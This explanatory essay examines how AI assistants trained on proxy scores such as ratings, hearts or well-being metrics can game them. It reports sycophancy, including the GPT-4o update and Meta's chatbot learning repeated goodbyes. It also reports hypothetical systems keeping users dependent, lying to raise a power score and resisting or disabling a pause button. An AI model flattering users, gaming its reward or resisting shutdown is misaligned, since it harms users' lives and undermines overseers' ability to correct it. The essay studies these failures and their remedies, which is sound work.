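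The theorem doesn't imply that every incomplete score is harmful. Saving Ana 20 minutes of paperwork gives her more time for everything else, so an assistant scored on minutes saved needn't take anything from her. The danger is greatest for products that compete for people's time and attention, such as Ben's.

Scoring a means as an end can be just as damaging. Suppose an AI coach earns 100 points when Ben makes a close friend and then doesn't need the coach for a year, and 5 points for every week he practises conversation with it. A year of practice earns 260 points, so a coach that maximises its points will keep him practising and keep him from making a friend. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a simple model, in which rewarding the means only a twentieth as much as the end is enough to keep the system from pursuing the end.

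### Raising the answer without improving the life

The assistant can raise Ben's answer to a survey question without doing him any good, even if the question covers his whole life, including his friends. Each way of doing this has a detectable sign, but detecting it requires data from outside the score.

| Method | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The assistant tells Ben he was right in every quarrel | Ratings rise straight after a chat, but not in a survey days later or in how his plans turn out |
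| Lowered expectations | It persuades him that most people are lonelier than he is | He also gives a higher rating to the same description of a stranger's life |
| Selecting who answers | It asks for ratings only after pleasant chats | Users picked at random give lower ratings |
| Changing what people want | It teaches him to care less about friends | His year is a gain by his new weights and a loss by his old ones |

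Selecting which users answer can bias the score as uneven dropout biases a trial, but the effect can be much larger. If half the users would rate their lives at 8 and half at 4, and 90% of the first group answer but only 30% of the second, the average answer is 7 instead of 6.

Flattery and lowered expectations are harder to classify. If Ben enjoys the compliments, a hedonist should count his pleasure as a benefit for as long as it lasts. But she would also have to count the pleasure he loses when he acts on bad advice.

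### Models trained on approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried training on approval in a working product, using the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to the chatbot's messages. They first built a model to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to win hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts users gave.

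They then trained new versions to score highly on these predictions, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and to people who had only just said hello. Users did give more hearts, as predicted, but hearts were no longer a reliable sign that users had been helped. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, while the drop in helpfulness could affect everyone.

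OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls this single-minded pursuit of approval sycophancy. OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

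A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the causes. It is better documented that OpenAI's checks failed to stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

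Neither case shows how sycophancy affects people's lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

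People found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13.

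In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who scored the chatbots on ratings or on users' choices would therefore pick the sycophantic version. A score based on mood over the three weeks would also have missed the harm, because the styles didn't differ in their effect on mood.

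These results are the closest evidence there is for Ben's case, but the effect is small. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be sycophantic rather than training it on approval, and they chose topics where agreement could do damage. They also removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so it may have been less warm than most products. As Ruan and colleagues point out, the study mainly compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, so it provides little evidence about how either compares with having no chatbot.

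### Incentives from maximising human power

Human power doesn't use self-reports, so it avoids their problems. But Heitzig and Potham list several unwanted incentives that their metric could create.

One way to raise the score is to manipulate what people believe about each other. Suppose Ben and his neighbour would each lend out their tools if they expected the other to, but each correctly believes that the other won't. An AI system could falsely tell each that the other has agreed. Both then lend their tools and can do more than before, so the lie raises the score. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people expect of others and what those others are likely to do.

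The system may also resist being switched off. Suppose Ben has 3 bits of power while the system is running and 1 bit while it isn't. A pause button gives him a further choice, worth up to 1 bit, but he loses 2 bits whenever he uses it. In their 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham prove for a simple model that the system will usually leave the pause button working, unless the system predicts that Ben will pause it too often or he depends on it too much. The more useful the system is, the stronger its reason to resist a pause. It will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because Ben's loss of power would be permanent.

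A system that maximised WELLBYs would have much the same incentive to avoid being paused. If it expected to produce 10,000 WELLBYs next year, it would count a year's pause as a loss of 10,000. It would have no reason to consider that the people who want to pause it may have noticed something the score leaves out.

Heitzig and Potham add that a system might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They aren't sure that all these effects are bad, since each occurs only when it increases people's total power. That is a weak defence of the lie to the neighbours, because it relies on the metric being questioned. The same incentive can also produce good behaviour. In a small simulation, a system trained to increase a person's power learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the person's way.

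### One blind spot for every system

A metric shared by all AI systems helps auditors catch these problems, because they need to learn only one procedure and can compare products directly. If one chatbot's users report unusually high satisfaction but see their friends less than users of other chatbots do, the difference will stand out.

The drawback of a shared metric is that anything it leaves out is missing for every system. Suppose ten firms each design their own metric, and each independently has a one in ten chance of leaving out friendships. The chance that all ten leave them out is one in ten billion. If the firms share one metric with the same chance of error, that chance rises to one in ten, although the average number of firms making the mistake is still one. If the shared metric does leave out friendships, Ben can't switch to a product that protects his, and nobody can find the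 fault by comparing the ten firms' scores, because every product has it.

A small error can do a lot of harm when it affects many people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o update. A fault that lowered each person's life satisfaction by 0.01 points for a year would cause a loss of 5 million WELLBYs.

But the calculation for the ten firms overstates the advantage of separate metrics, because firms that all train on ratings and time spent already miss most of the same things. Replacing those scores with a broad measure of well-being could remove more errors than it spreads across firms, provided that firms don't train their systems to maximise that measure.

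### What the remedies can do

Heitzig and Potham's own protection is soft maximisation. The system chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β sets how strongly it favours higher scores, so it sometimes takes a lower-scoring action. For example, doing nothing might score 0, helping Ben 1, and deceiving him 3.

| β | Does nothing | Helps | Deceives |
|---|---|---|---|
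| 2 | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 27% | 54% |

Lowering β reduces the deception but also makes the system more likely to do nothing. Soft maximisation therefore works best when the false gains are small. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put a smaller weight on hearts. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" still almost tripled.

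Scoring several things at once helps if the scores cover what would otherwise suffer. But Meta's chatbot had separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and both still fell as the weight on hearts increased. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is already very helpful, which resembles the floors that Ruan and colleagues propose for each dimension of flourishing. Ruan and colleagues say, however, that their set of metrics is not "a ready-made universal reward function". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves every omitted good unchanged, any gain in a suitable score is a real gain. For Ben, this would mean a rule that the assistant must not reduce his time with friends. But someone has to think of friends before writing that rule, and a general rule against changing anything else is hard to define.

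Keeping one measure out of training seems the most promising remedy. The developer could train on ratings of chats while an independent body asked randomly chosen users about their friendships. About 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, by the usual sample-size formula. The independent body would need authority to block releases. OpenAI's expert testers provided this kind of check, but the company overruled them. It has since promised to block releases over concerns like theirs, even when its numbers look good.

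A measure kept out of training can still become a target if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a firm builds 20 equally good versions, surveys 250 users of each and releases the one with the highest score. If individual users' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score an average of about 0.24 points above the mean of all the versions by chance alone. A fresh survey of the winner would correct this, unless the firm kept trying new versions until one passed.

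Revising the metric regularly is the remedy with the most theory behind it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that welfare keeps rising if people repeatedly change the score to cover whatever would currently add the most welfare for the resources it uses. When Ben chats for one hour a week, a second hour would add 0.41 to his welfare and subtract 0.17 by reducing his time with friends, so scoring chats is right. When he chats for six hours, a seventh would add 0.20 and subtract 0.27, so the developer should score time with friends instead. The proof requires that the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and doesn't prevent people from making them. It also assumes that people know what they value most, and a developer who forgot about friendships lacked that knowledge.

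Companies sometimes revise their targets. According to the Partnership on AI post, YouTube tried from 2012 to 2016 to reach a billion hours of viewing a day, but it also suppressed clickbait and added measures of user satisfaction and social responsibility. Viewing fell when it penalised clickbait, then recovered within a few months. The post doesn't establish whether users were better off, because YouTube never explained exactly what the new measures were.

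A metric that everyone shares is harder to revise. If the formula changes between two years, a rise from 10,000 to 12,000 WELLBYs may reflect the new formula rather than more benefit, so developers would have to calculate both versions for a while. They would also have to switch together. OpenAI could start withdrawing its update after four days because it needed nobody else's agreement, but a regulator who found a fault in a shared metric would have to get every developer to stop training on it.
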